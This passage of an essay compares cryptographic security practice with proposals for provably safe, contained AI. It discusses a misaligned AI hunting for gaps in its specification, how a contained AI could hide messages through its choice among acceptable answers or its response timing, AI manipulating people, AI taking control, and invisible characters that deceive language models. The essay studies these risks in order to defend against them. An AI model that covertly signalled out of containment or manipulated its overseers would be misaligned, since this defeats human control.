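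Nobody knows which property of the parameters to prove. This is a harder problem than the length of the proof, since computers can check very long proofs and a smaller model might have the same abilities. In their 2022 series on pragmatic AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that theory is more limited for deep learning than for cryptography. They added that information security specialists improve their defences step by step rather than look for airtight guarantees, and that even RSA depends on an unproved assumption. A reader objected that cryptography owed many of its advances to people who aimed for rigorous guarantees. Hendrycks and Woodside agreed that encryption suits proofs, but replied that security involves much more, such as keeping the keys private.

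In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests a way around the problem. In a toy example, his team trained a network to add numbers, automatically turned what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, which can then replace the network. Addition has a clear definition of a correct answer, and we don't yet know how far the method extends to tasks that lack one.

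Trained models also differ less from ciphers than they seem to. People trust AES because it has withstood decades of attacks, not because a reduction shows that it is secure. Developers could come to trust a trained model in the same way if they had falsifiable claims to test. But each model gets little time under attack, because developers replace their leading models every few months, whereas AES has stayed the same since 2001.

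### The system as its own adversary

Unlike an encryption scheme, a misaligned AI might itself look for gaps in its specification, which is why Yudkowsky compares AI safety with computer security. Bridge engineers have to find one design that stands up, but security engineers have to find one that withstands every attack, so they start by assuming that any new idea is broken. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers need the same attitude.

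He also says that if everything goes well, the AI isn't an adversary. He suggests asking whether an AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, it may already be searching for a way to harm them, and nobody should run a program whose search they hope will fail. He accepts containment as a possible backup, but he wants the first defence to be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm.

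Dalrymple's programme puts containment first. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a suitable vessel. The AI stays in a sealed environment and sends out only software or other products that come with proofs.

A clever AI could hide messages in its answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, its choice among them can convey ten bits. In reply, Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one allowed, with extra rules to break ties. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per request. A cryptographer would add that 1,000 requests still allow up to 1,000 bits, and that the AI's response time must not depend on anything it wants to communicate.

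A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how much economically valuable work such a restricted AI could do, and how anyone could specify that it must not exploit human psychology. Dalrymple answered that tasks with provably unique solutions could eventually account for 5% to 12% of GDP. Restricting the AI to those tasks would also largely avoid the problem of specifying psychological exploitation, but it would leave most of the economy to systems without such guarantees.

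Cryptographers have some experience with hostile insiders. In the 1970s, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed two versions of a protocol on the assumption that everyone taking part would follow it. By the 1990s people had to worry about participants who cheat, and neither version was secure against them. Later definitions let the adversary control some of the participants. But the honest participants still run a program that anyone can read, whereas nobody can reliably tell from an AI model's weights whether the model is honest.

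### Attackers that improve with the product

Cryptographers can usually make a scheme much harder to attack without making it much slower. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES raises the number of scrambling rounds from 10 to 14, about 40% more work, but multiplies the number of keys an attacker would have to try by 2^128. If the attacker is the AI system itself, making the product more capable also makes the attacker more capable, and nobody knows of a setting like key length that would give defenders such a large advantage.

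Yudkowsky doubts that people could ever know they were secure against a superintelligence. He expects that one able to communicate with people could manipulate them, because human brains have no security guarantees. Ammann replies by stating a limit on the adversary, as a good threat model should. Her approach is for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but can't discover and exploit new laws of physics just by thinking about them. Developers would have to know when a system had passed that limit.

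Proof checking offers a partial answer, because a correct checker rejects a false proof however clever its author is. More capable AI also helps people write proofs. Early in 2025 Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson replies that the hardest steps are writing the model and the specification, and that help will come too late if people need a superintelligence for those. Ammann agrees that people shouldn't hand this work over to AI completely, because a misaligned assistant could introduce the errors that the proof is supposed to exclude. She wants narrow AI systems to suggest parts of the model and human experts to check them.

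### Learning from failures

Rogaway expects the first version of a complicated definition to contain mistakes. Cryptographers corrected their definitions after somebody broke a scheme, and the field survived each failure. SIKE and HAWK were still candidates for standardization when researchers broke them. But if a flawed definition of alignment led developers to trust an AI that then took control, nobody could correct it afterward.

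Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and his colleague Nicholas Boucher give a reason to worry even about failures that people survive. They collected security proofs that had failed in practice. In one, Anderson himself had used a logic for analysing protocols to verify an electronic purse, and later found that the purse's two encryption keys weren't properly tied together. Another was Lawrence Paulson's well-known 1999 proof about TLS, a protocol that people have since broken about once a year. Paulson told them that researchers still can't write proofs detailed enough to capture what happens in real systems.

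Anderson and Boucher explain the pattern partly by how research communities work. People learn to write proofs within a genre that sets what a model normally contains, and they tend to miss problems outside it. Error handling is a common example, and both Bleichenbacher's attack and the attack on SSH exploited it. Problems that span groups take even longer to fix. Researchers once gave IBM ten months' warning of attacks on a security device for banks, but the company's hardware and software teams spent the time arguing over whose fault it was.

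Anderson and Boucher's most recent example involves invisible characters that change the order in which a screen displays text. They found that these characters could deceive language models as well as programmers reading source code. Most of the affected programming tools were soon fixed, but most of the language models weren't. They attribute the difference mainly to culture, because people who maintain compilers are used to issuing patches quickly and people who build neural networks generally aren't.

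A formal approach to alignment could still succeed despite this history. AI developers could adopt better habits, and they can learn from failures while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. A team could publish a definition, let others look for a model that meets it and still misbehaves, and revise the definition if they find one. The remaining risk is that a definition withstands every attack on weaker models and then fails on a stronger one, as definitions of secure encryption failed when attackers gained new abilities.
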